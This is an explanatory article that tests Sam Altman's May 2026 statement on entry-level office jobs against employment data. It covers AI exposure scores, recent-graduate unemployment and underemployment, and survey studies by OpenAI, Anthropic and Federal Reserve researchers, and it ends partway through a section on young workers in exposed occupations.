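# Entry-level office jobs and AI: the employment data behind Sam Altman's May 2026 statement

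## What Altman said, and what would test it

Entry-level white-collar jobs are the office and professional jobs people usually take at the start of their careers, such as junior programmer, paralegal, bookkeeping assistant and first-year analyst. Much of the work is drafting, summarizing, checking and coding, which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also do. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and executives have argued over whether employers now need fewer beginners.

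On 26 May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. Some research published by then seems to point the other way, most prominently a Stanford study of payroll records, which found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Whether the study and the statement conflict depends on what Altman meant, and his wording was less precise than most of the headlines about it.

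### The interview in Sydney

Altman spoke by video link at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, where the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, interviewed him. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he said that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology when they launched ChatGPT but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic consequences. As an example, he said he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now" and was "delighted to be wrong about this". He still defended having raised the alarm, saying he had seen a real risk that people ought to discuss. He added "and it still may", presumably meaning that the losses may yet come. Reuters noted that he cited no jobs numbers, and that several companies, including the Commonwealth Bank, had announced that AI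 was replacing some of their jobs.

In the same interview, Altman predicted that there would be no "jobs apocalypse" of the kind some other AI companies talk about. No employment record from 2025 or 2026 can settle that prediction, but his remark about entry-level jobs concerns the past, so it can be checked against existing data.

Altman said he now understood better why the losses had not come, and credited the "human part" of work. He had let an AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, an office chat service, but went back to answering some of them himself because people care about dealing with people. This is weak evidence about entry-level jobs, because people want a chief executive's personal attention for who he is, and a first-year analyst who cleans up spreadsheets is not in that position.

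According to the host's account, Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), a second reason was that businesses had barely begun to use what the models could do, and economic adoption was "still very early". The jobs may last if customers and colleagues insist on a human being, but if companies are just slow to adopt AI, the losses are only delayed, which would fit Altman's remark that the risk may still arrive.

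OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported that the company expected to file confidentially for a US offering within weeks, and might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, mentioned the planned offerings of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic in the headline alongside the two chief executives' softer forecasts, but gave no evidence that the offerings led to the softer forecasts.

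Altman said that fewer jobs had been lost than he had expected, but he gave neither number. His statement would be true if he had expected a million losses and 400,000 occurred, or if he had expected 50,000 and none occurred. Media and bank accounts described his earlier expectation differently. Reuters wrote that AI had not claimed as many white-collar jobs as he had "feared", while Commonwealth Bank wrote that the effect was not nearly as bad as he had once "predicted". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) linked the error to earlier projections that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs. Readers can check his statement against a published projection, but not against a private fear.

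### What he had forecast

Altman's public forecasts before 2026 were vaguer than the word "wrong" suggests. Two remarks quoted by Fortune (2023) include no quantity or date. In June 2023, an interviewer in India asked him whether people should worry about becoming redundant. He replied that "some jobs will go away", but argued that the world wants so much more software than programmers can supply that tripling each programmer's output would still not meet the demand. That October, he said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that "we are really going to have to do something about this transition".

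Altman became more specific in June 2025, though mostly about what AI could do. Fore (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can rival someone with a PhD*, reported that he said AI could already perform tasks equal to those of an entry-level employee. On his brother's podcast, Altman then said that "a lot of jobs will go away" and that many others would change dramatically, adding that people had always been good at finding new things to do. He did not explain how AI's ability to do a junior employee's tasks would affect how many junior employees have work.

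Later the same month, he took the optimistic side at a live recording of the technology podcast Hard Fork, where he appeared with Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer. Casey Newton, the podcast's co-host, described the exchange in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*. Both men rejected Anthropic's warnings of near-term job loss, arguing that technology spreads through society more slowly than Anthropic supposed. According to a paraphrase on a recruitment site, College Recruiter's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025), Altman argued that AI would help people early in their careers by shortening the time they need to become useful, and Lightcap said that OpenAI's business customers were not describing any mass elimination of junior roles. Altman did not deny that there would be losses. According to the headline of Barchart's article on the event, he warned of "real pain" and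 of whole categories of jobs going away.

Eleven months before Sydney, Altman had already said in public that entry-level jobs would not collapse soon, so Rogelberg was only partly right to call the Sydney remarks a reversal of Altman's June 2025 warnings.

Altman came closest to a testable forecast in July 2025, when he told a Federal Reserve conference on large banks that some areas of work would be "totally, totally gone" and named customer support (Cyber Daily, *Altman says AI won’t create a job apocalypse*, 2026). Employment in customer support can be tracked, but he set no deadline. In August 2025 he was optimistic again, calling it probably the most exciting time ever to start a career (Coacci, *While AI wipes out entry-level roles, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it’s*, 2025). In another August interview, which Fortune (2025) covered, he acknowledged predictions that AI would replace half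 of the entry-level white-collar workforce in as little as five years, and said that even leaders like himself could not see ten years ahead.

In February 2026, Altman expected the effect of AI doing jobs to become "palpable" over the next few years, according to Fortune (2026). A March article in Fortune (2026) reports that he warned those years would bring "a painful adjustment". This timeline did not publicly commit him to large job losses by May. He does not seem to have published a figure for the impact he expected when he said "more impact by now".

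Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the numerical forecast in this debate. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May 2025, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. US unemployment was then around 4 percent, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, so he was describing a rise of roughly six to sixteen percentage points. The forecast window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Altman spoke in Sydney just as it opened, so stable employment figures in the spring of 2026 could not refute Amodei even if they supported Altman. Amodei's forecast is hard to refute at any date because he said only that these losses "could" happen. It does indicate how large a loss of entry-level jobs someone who expects a catastrophe has in mind.

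Amodei's tone had changed by May 2026. Rogelberg quoted him as saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time and multiplies their output. Her article also misstates his old forecast as half of all white-collar jobs, when it was half of entry-level ones. Anthropic still warned of the danger. In the week of the Sydney interview, its co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale, Axios reported.

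Altman went further after Sydney. He wrote that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, which he had not expected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* reports that he was still uncertain about the long run.

In October 2026, at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Altman shifted his emphasis back toward disruption. He said AI would entirely take over "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least in their present form, though more slowly than many people expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*). He said young people should welcome this, because those with drive and new skills tend to do well when everything is changing. His disappointment was with MBA students who chase whatever was fashionable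 five years earlier, but Fore's headline and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI*, applied it to a whole generation. Altman gave advice on starting a career in a changing market, but neither article reports him saying anything about how many entry-level jobs that market still had.

### OpenAI's own figures, and how to score a job

A month before Altman's statement in Sydney, OpenAI published a study that does contain employment numbers. Readers need to know what an exposure score is to understand that study or nearly any other research on the subject.

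Economists treat an occupation as a set of tasks, usually those listed in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and rate whether a language model could help with each one. The most widely used ratings come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who included OpenAI researchers. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), OpenAI's April study, counts a task as exposed if, according to those ratings, a language model could affect it directly or with additional tools. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the share of its working time spent on exposed tasks.

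A second kind of score uses records of what people actually do with AI. Richmond took work-related conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts in the second half of 2025, sorted them by task, and compared each task's share of the conversations with its share of all working time in the United States. If a task turns up in ChatGPT as often as its share of working time would suggest, it counts as fully realized. If it turns up half as often, it counts as half. Anything above the expected rate counts as one, so that a very popular use cannot inflate the score. In symbols, let *w* be a task's share of working time in the occupation, let *e* be 1 for an exposed task and 0 for any other, and let *u* be the intensity of use:

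theoretical exposure = sum of *w* × *e*

observed exposure = sum of *w* × *e* × min(*u*, 1)

An invented bookkeeping assistant works 40 hours a week, with 16 spent entering invoices, 8 writing payment reminders, 4 checking bank statements, and 12 opening the post and visiting clients. If a language model could affect everything except the post and the visits, theoretical exposure is 28 hours out of 40, or 70 percent. In this example, invoice entry appears in ChatGPT at half the expected rate, reminders at twice the expected rate, and statement checking never. Reminders count at a maximum weight of 1, so the observed score is (16 × 0.5 + 8 × 1 + 4 × 0) ÷ 40, or 40 percent.

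Neither number means that the assistant has lost or will lose work. Court reporters rank near the top on some exposure measures, yet the law in most US jurisdictions still requires a human to certify the transcript. The observed score is also limited because Richmond does not know ChatGPT users' occupations and infers use in a job from the tasks in their conversations. The data come from consumer accounts, so they leave out companies' use of AI through their own systems, where much of the replacement of staff would probably happen.

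Richmond's main argument is that exposure alone is too blunt to predict which jobs will come under pressure, so he added two measures. Human necessity records whether a job needs a person because of the law, the relationship with a client or the physical nature of the work. It is a more careful and stricter version of Altman's "human part", since it excludes a mere preference for talking to people, such as callers have with customer service staff. Demand elasticity measures how much more of a service people would buy if it became cheaper. If a 10 percent price cut raises purchases by 15 percent, the elasticity is −1.5, and the extra business may keep everyone employed even though each worker produces more. If purchases hardly change, fewer workers are needed.

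OpenAI's summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), reports the result for 921 occupations covering about 148 million US jobs. The table lists the four groups with their exposure scores and unemployment rates, all from Richmond.

| Group of occupations | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
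| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Likely to reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The boundaries between these groups are uncertain. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, estimated the elasticities, and Richmond presents them as rough approximations. He lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should push them toward growth, while OpenAI's summary gives them as an example of work that will reorganize.

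The unemployment rates are more reliable because they come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey used to calculate the official rate. Unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three groups with high exposure to AI and by 0.6 points in the group with the least. If AI had been putting large numbers of office workers out of work, we would expect unemployment to have risen more in the groups with high exposure. For workers as a whole, OpenAI's figures are consistent with what Altman said a month later.

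These figures show much less about beginners. Richmond gives no breakdown by age. He groups unemployed people by their most recent occupation, so a graduate who has never held a job belongs to none of the four groups. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a café counts as an employed food-service worker. Someone who stops looking for work and returns to university no longer counts as unemployed. OpenAI conceded that the pattern does not prove that AI has had no effect, and that some changes may show up first in "hiring, entry-level opportunities, wages, or the composition of work" before any appear in layoffs.

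### How jobs disappear without layoffs

Employment at the end of a year equals employment at the start, plus hires, minus separations, which include dismissals, resignations and retirements. A firm with 100 junior staff might lose 30 every year for ordinary reasons. If it hires 30 replacements a year, the number of juniors stays the same. If it hires only 20 a year, it has 90 juniors after one year and 80 after two, without dismissing anyone. The firm has no layoff to announce, and the people it would otherwise have hired may never learn that the posts existed.

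This matters most for young workers. Most studies of the question define early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25, so about a quarter of them turn 26 and leave the group each year. Even if they all stay in their jobs, the number of early-career workers in an occupation will fall unless employers keep hiring new ones.

Amodei's scenario followed the same order. As Axios described it, companies first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only then replace the people they have. Axios also disclosed that it asks its own managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves the position. A rule like that can shrink a staff for years without a single separation that anyone would attribute to AI. Altman's word was "eliminated", and it is unclear whether he would apply it to a job that an employer chose not to fill.

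Most research on the subject compares groups of occupations. Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure to AI, divide them into quintiles from the least exposed (first) to the most exposed (fifth), and follow employment in each. Suppose employment of young workers rises from 100 to 102 in the fifth quintile and from 100 to 110 in the first. Employment in the fifth quintile has grown, but it has declined relative to the first because it is about 7 percent below the 110 it would have reached at the same growth rate.

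A 7 percent shortfall relative to the comparison group is easy to misreport as 7 percent of jobs lost, but no jobs were lost in the example. The gap could even come entirely from growth in the comparison group, for example if a building boom pulled young people into construction while office hiring went on as before. Relative declines still matter, because an occupation that doesn't grow in a growing economy offers beginners a smaller share of the available openings.

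An employment gap that opens after November 2022 between the occupations most and least exposed to AI doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Occupations in the fifth quintile, the most exposed, tend to involve a desk and a screen, while the least exposed include roofers, electricians and construction laborers. The two kinds of work respond differently to interest rates, government spending and how many people firms hired a few years earlier, so these could also have contributed to the gap. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher has to estimate what employment would have been without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore look for a pre-trend, meaning a gap that was already opening before ChatGPT came out, which would suggest that something else started it. They also control for other influences, such as education or industry, by comparing only workers who are alike in those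 respects. These methods can make a causal explanation more or less believable, but they rarely settle the question.

### Three claims that data can test

Altman's sentence can carry at least three different claims, and the evidence bears on each of them differently.

The easiest claim to defend is that AI has not eliminated jobs on a mass scale. Evidence against it would include national unemployment climbing toward Amodei's 10 percent, a steep fall in total office employment, or unemployment rising faster in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. OpenAI's unemployment figures show no sign of this up to early 2026. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, an assessment that Fortune (2026) contrasted with Amodei's warnings. The claim has fairly good support, since economists at both companies reached the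 same conclusion even though their chief executives disagree in public.

But this test is easy to pass, because beginners in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. The national unemployment rate could stay fairly steady even if new graduates had a bad few years. If these beginners made up 3 percent of the workforce and one in ten of them became unemployed, the national rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points, a change that could have many other causes.

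Altman's words most naturally suggest a stronger claim, that few entry-level office jobs have disappeared. Datasets seldom mark jobs as entry-level, so researchers use age and occupation instead, which misses a 35-year-old changing careers and includes a 24-year-old who already manages a team. By that measure, the strongest evidence against the claim would be an absolute fall in the number of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment held steady for older workers in the same occupations and for people of the same age in less exposed ones. A sustained drop in hiring of young people into exposed jobs would also count against the claim, even if separations stayed flat. A relative decline alone is weaker evidence. It would contradict the claim that beginners in exposed jobs have done as well as other beginners, but Altman did not quite say that.

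The unemployment rate among recent graduates is a limited test of Altman's statement. It covers every field of study, and it can rise either because more people are looking for work or because fewer are finding it.

The remaining claim is that AI has caused little of whatever loss there has been. A shortfall in young people's employment would count against this claim only if it began after employers had usable AI and persisted after controlling for factors such as education and industry. The shortfall should be larger at firms that adopted AI than at similar firms that did not. It should also be concentrated where AI takes over tasks (automating use) and weaker or absent where AI helps people do them (complementary use), because a general slump in office hiring would not be expected to differ between the two. Employers' own statements that AI replaced certain jobs are more direct evidence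 of cause than these comparisons, but employers may have reasons to prefer that explanation to a less flattering one.

This claim can be true even if the claim about entry-level jobs is false. If high borrowing costs had led companies to stop recruiting graduates, the jobs would be gone but AI would not be the cause. AI may also remove some junior jobs while growth elsewhere in the same firms creates others, so that the total barely changes even though AI had an effect. Altman's later remark that AI has been a net creator of jobs is also a causal claim, which is harder to test, and a steady employment total would not be enough to establish it.

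## Unemployment among recent graduates in official statistics

The quickest way to check Altman's remark is to look up the unemployment rate for recent graduates. Most articles take it from *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, a set of charts that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York updates every quarter. The bank calculates its rates from the Current Population Survey (CPS). It defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are not studying, and it compares them with all workers aged 16 to 65. Poleg explains in *Graduate unemployment* that the rates are seasonally adjusted three-month averages and that they are the bank's own research calculations, not estimates by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

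On this measure, 3.6 percent of recent graduates were unemployed in March 2019 and 5.6 percent in March 2026, according to a notice from the New York Fed (2026). Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025) reported a rate close to 6 percent in April 2025, compared with just above 4 percent for the whole workforce, and quoted an Oxford Economics economist who saw some of the first evidence that AI was eliminating entry-level office jobs. The latest rate, for the third quarter of 2026, is 5.2 percent, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com.

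*New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) uses the same data to report early 2026 unemployment rates of 4.2 percent for all workers and 7.2 percent for people aged 22 to 27 without a degree. Recent graduates therefore have a higher unemployment rate than the average worker but a lower one than people their age without a degree. By comparison, unemployment among people in their early to mid-20s rose above 16 percent after the Great Recession, according to The New York Times. The national rate had fallen to 4.0 percent by November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

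### When graduates lost their advantage

Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole. Olson compares the two rates using 12-month averages that go back to 1990. The graduates' advantage was largest in mid-2010, when about 7 percent of them and nearly 10 percent of all workers were unemployed. It disappeared in February 2019 and had not returned by early 2026, when the graduates' rate was 1.4 points above the overall rate, their largest disadvantage on record.

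ChatGPT came out too late to explain why graduates fell behind in 2019. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* makes this argument, noting that graduates were already losing ground when businesses still reported little use of AI. This is a good argument about how the gap began, but most of the rise in graduates' unemployment came after ChatGPT's release. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that the graduates' rate in early 2026 was 1.6 points higher than three years before, which puts it at about 4.0 percent in early 2023. Leaving aside the pandemic spike, only about 0.4 of the 2.0 points added since March 2019 had arrived by early 2023. Other workers' unemployment also rose over those three years, so part of the increase has nothing to do with being a graduate,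 but the timing is consistent with AI having made an older problem worse.

The measured rise in unemployment depends heavily on which years and ages are compared. Economists writing for the New York Fed about remote work found that the average unemployment rate for graduates under 29 rose only from 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, according to FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates*. The second period includes 2022, when employers were still hiring strongly.

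Cline and Kaymak, in the Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (2025), looked at how the higher rate comes about. Unemployment rises if more people become unemployed each month, or if those already unemployed take longer to get out of it. Between 1976 and 2000, the graduates aged 22 to 27 who became unemployed in an average month equaled 1.8 percent of those with jobs. In the year to June 2025 the figure was 1.9 percent, almost the same. But the share of unemployed graduates who left unemployment each month fell from 47.0 to 37.1 percent. If both flows stayed constant, the unemployment rate would settle at

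entry rate ÷ (entry rate + exit rate)

which gives 1.8 ÷ 48.8, or 3.7 percent, for the earlier period and 1.9 ÷ 39.0, or 4.9 percent, for the later one. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the slower exits. Cline and Kaymak also checked whether graduates had become less likely to give up looking, which would slow exits too, and found that the change lay in how fast they found jobs.

So young graduates take longer to find a job than they used to, but they are not losing jobs much faster. FlowingData's *More difficult for recent graduates to find jobs* (2026) cites a consistent Washington Post finding that, at one point in the summer of 2025, people entering the workforce made up a larger share of the unemployed than at any time since the late 1980s. A drop in hiring caused by AI would look much the same, but young college graduates' job-finding rate began to decline around 2000.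 By about 2019 it had fallen to the level of high-school graduates, whose own rate had been fairly stable. Cline and Kaymak allow that AI may be affecting some job searches now, though it cannot explain a decline that long.

### The chart O'Brien criticized

In 2025 Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, published *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*. The article criticizes a New York Fed chart that breaks down unemployment by college major, not the series above, which is on the same site. The chart showed unemployment of 7.5 percent among recent graduates in computer engineering and 6.1 percent among those in computer science, and many commentators concluded that technical degrees had stopped paying off.

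That chart uses data from the 2023 American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly household survey. The ACS is much larger than the CPS but still includes few people of the right age with any one major. O'Brien calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for the unemployment rate of 4 to 11 percent for computer engineering majors and 2 to 12 percent for physics majors.

This objection applies much less to the time series, which pools every major. It still applies somewhat, because the CPS is a smaller survey and its estimates for narrow groups fluctuate. HR Dive reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics unemployment rate for bachelor's degree holders aged 20 to 24 rose from 6.8 percent in September 2024 to 9.7 percent a year later, and sampling error probably accounts for some of that rise. For the same reason, I am wary of reading much into the fall from 5.6 to 5.2 percent during 2026.

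 A 12-month average that stays above zero for seven years is much harder to put down to chance.

O'Brien also objects to using the unemployment rate because it can fall just because discouraged people stop looking for work. He prefers the employment rate, the share of everyone in a group who has a job. Among recent graduates in computer and information sciences, unemployment rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023, but 90 percent had jobs in 2023, well above the level in the decade before the pandemic.

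The employment rate does change the picture for young people in general. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* found that it had fallen for 22- to 25-year-olds with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without. Many of those without degrees had stopped looking for work, which held down their unemployment rate and made the problem look specific to graduates. The difference in participation is long-standing. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* reports that between 2006 and 2025 the share of young people working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points among those without degrees and by 0.8 among graduates. *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly* points out that same-age comparisons are also a little unfair to graduates, because a 23-year-old who went to college has had less time to settle into work than one who did not.

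The unemployment data therefore show a real weakness in the job market for recent graduates, but other young people seem to face it too. This counts against the idea that AI hurts only graduates. It does not quite rule out AI as a cause because, as a reader commented under the EIG article, graduates who cannot find office work may take jobs in shops and restaurants that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees.

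### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The CPS generally counts people as unemployed only if they have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks, so its unemployment figures leave out graduates who settle for bar work, return to university or give up looking. This can make a falling unemployment rate misleading. In November 2026, the national rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point even though the number of jobs shrank by 6,000, because, as Rainey reports, the labor force lost about 178,000 people.

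In an invented group of 1,000 recent graduates, 540 have office jobs. Employers then cut or fail to fill 100 of those jobs. Of the 100 graduates who would have held them, 70 find work in shops, restaurants and warehouses, 15 go back to university, 13 stop looking and 2 keep searching.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In office jobs | 540 | 440 |
| In other jobs | 360 | 430 |
| Looking for work | 50 | 52 |
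| Studying or not looking | 50 | 78 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Employment rate | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| Share of employed graduates outside office jobs | 40.0% | 49.4% |

Nearly a fifth of the office jobs have disappeared, and unemployment has risen by less than 0.4 percentage points, about as much as the actual unemployment rate fell between March and the third quarter of 2026.

The loss is obvious in the last row, though, and the New York Fed publishes a similar measure, the underemployment rate, which is the share of employed recent graduates whose occupations do not usually require a bachelor's degree. It was 41.5 percent in early 2026, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*, and 42.5 percent in the third quarter. The rate is high, but according to *Class of 2026*, a series of articles from the Economic Policy Institute,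 a think tank, it has risen only slightly in three years and was higher as late as 2017. If graduates had been pushed out of degree-level jobs on the scale of the example, and most had taken jobs that do not require a degree, the rate should have jumped.

Underemployment is also an imperfect measure. The New York Fed cautions that underemployed graduates are not necessarily in low-paid or unskilled work. Many entry-level office jobs, including customer service, do not usually require a degree, so a graduate who moves from a help desk to a shop counter counts as underemployed in both jobs.

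Unemployment among recent graduates fell in 2026, but the unemployment and underemployment rates together give no sign that the improvement came from more degree-level work. Out of every 1,000 recent graduates in the labor force in March, 56 were unemployed and about 392 were underemployed, leaving 552 in jobs that usually require a degree. The same calculation for the third quarter gives 545, a difference too small to call a decline.

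Neither rate includes graduates who want a job but are not looking for one. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) adds them, using CPS records up to August 2026 for people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raises the group's unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. This broader rate showed no statistically significant increase in the summer of 2026, the season when new graduates enter the labor market and their unemployment is normally highest. The group's official unemployment rate also did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

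Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years, so their result is evidence against a sudden break in 2026 but offers little evidence about the rise since 2019. A sample of this size could also miss a modest increase.

Graduate unemployment has risen partly because more people are looking for work. EPI finds that the share of young graduates doing so has grown and that employment has not kept up. But in a healthier job market, these additional job seekers would presumably have found work.

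### How far this supports Altman

National unemployment was about 4.2 percent when Altman spoke and 4.0 percent six months later, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei warned of. The graduate figures also rule out a very large loss of entry-level jobs. If employers had eliminated half of the degree-level jobs that recent graduates hold, roughly 275 out of every 1,000 graduates in the labor force would have had to become unemployed, take jobs that don't require a degree, or stop looking for work. About 20 more per 1,000 are unemployed than in March 2019, underemployment is below its 2017 level, and Fairlie and Wu found no surge in the number who had stopped looking.

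A loss of 5 percent of those jobs, however, would affect about 28 graduates in every 1,000, a change that could easily go unnoticed among the movements described above. Altman's remark is compatible with such a loss, since he never said how many lost jobs he had expected.

Because this series combines all fields of study, it cannot show whether AI caused any of the unemployment among recent graduates. Oxford Economics' 2025 interpretation went beyond what these numbers support, and the fall to 5.2 percent does not prove that AI has done no harm.

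## Survey studies that compare jobs by AI exposure

The graduate unemployment rate combines trainee accountants with trainee nurses, so researchers looking for an effect of AI have to separate people by the work they do. The CPS records each respondent's occupation, which researchers can match to an AI exposure score. Several US studies have done this since the summer of 2025. They find little or no effect on workers as a whole, but some find that fewer young people are starting work in exposed occupations.

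### Unemployment among workers of all ages

*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) divides occupations into quintiles using an AI exposure score that Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2021. Felten's team asked about 2,000 online gig workers how closely various uses of AI related to each human ability listed in O*NET, then scored occupations by the abilities they require. Genetic counselors and financial examiners rank near the top, and dancers and construction helpers near the bottom. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

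People who lose their jobs to AI might retire or change careers instead of becoming unemployed, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag checked for that too. Workers in the most exposed quintile were the least likely to have left the labor force a year later, and the share who left had been roughly flat since 2022. They were also less likely than in 2018 to move to a less exposed occupation.

SIEPR later reran the unemployment comparison with data into 2026 and found that the rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed quintile and 0.85 for the least exposed. SIEPR concludes that unemployment is still not rising faster among exposed workers. That is true of the whole period, but more than half of the most exposed quintile's increase came after the beginning of 2025, while the rate for the least exposed fell slightly. We would expect this pattern if AI had started to displace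 office workers, or if office hiring had slowed for some other reason. In OpenAI's figures, which group occupations differently, unemployment still rose more slowly in exposed jobs between early 2024 and early 2026.

If unemployment rises equally for exposed and other workers in a mild slowdown, something may still be hurting the exposed workers in particular, because they are better paid and more educated, and such people usually keep their jobs more easily when the economy weakens. Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, adjusted for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations in a 2026 study. They still found no relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

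The Budget Lab also runs a CPS-based tracker, which has likewise shown little relationship between exposure and total employment. The lab's 2025 report looked at the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the jobs most at risk should shrink. The researchers described a broadly stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in an article for Brookings. According to a separate Brookings review of the research, the mix has changed over the past three years at a pace similar to that in the years after 1984 and 1996, when computers and then the internet spread through business.

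This is good evidence against mass displacement. But the occupational mix, like the national unemployment rate, would barely change if job losses were limited to beginners.

Earnings offer another check, because employers who need fewer people in an occupation should be under less pressure to pay them well. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the less exposed occupations so that their combined trend matches that of the exposed ones before ChatGPT, then measures how far the two diverge afterward. Earnings rose in highly exposed occupations. That could mean demand for these workers held up, but average earnings also rise when an occupation takes on fewer beginners, who are usually its lowest-paid members.

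### Anthropic's test

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published *Labor market impacts of AI* in March 2026. Their exposure score counts tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast, but only if enough people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do them at work. The score gives full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use that helps a person do the task.

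Suppose Claude's users fully automate invoice entry, which takes up 16 of the invented bookkeeping assistant's 40 hours, and use Claude to help with payment reminders, which take up 8. If they never ask it to check bank statements, the job scores (16 + 4) ÷ 40, or 50 percent, because the hours Claude only helps with count half. Among real jobs, computer programmers score 75 percent and data entry keyers 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

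Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest AI exposure scores with those who score zero. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen very slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it should detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. But one percentage point of unemployment in a quarter of the workforce is about 370,000 people, based on the 148 million jobs in OpenAI's study, so a smaller loss could go undetected.

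Anthropic, like OpenAI, has an interest in the answer because it sells products that employers may buy to save on staff and has reason to worry about a public backlash over jobs. Its incentives conflict, because evidence of heavy job losses would support Amodei's warnings but could damage the company's reputation. Outsiders can check much of the work, since the CPS is public and Anthropic publishes anonymized data on how people use Claude. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which does not sell AI, reached a similar result for young workers.

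### Young people entering exposed jobs

Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment was rising slowly among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not their jobs were exposed to AI. In their figures, as in OpenAI's, unemployed people are classified by their last job. They point out that fewer than 1 percent of workers aged 22 to 27 have never had a job and so can't be classified this way, but a computer science graduate who has only worked at a supermarket checkout still counts as an unemployed cashier.

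*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a January 2026 paper by Dallas Fed researchers Atkinson and Yamco, avoids the problem by looking at employment instead. They divided occupations into thirds using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and used 12-month averages to smooth the data. Among people aged 20 to 24, the employment share of the most exposed third fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a proportional decline of about 5.5 percent. Employment in the other groups, including workers aged 25 to 55 in the same occupations, rose or held roughly steady.

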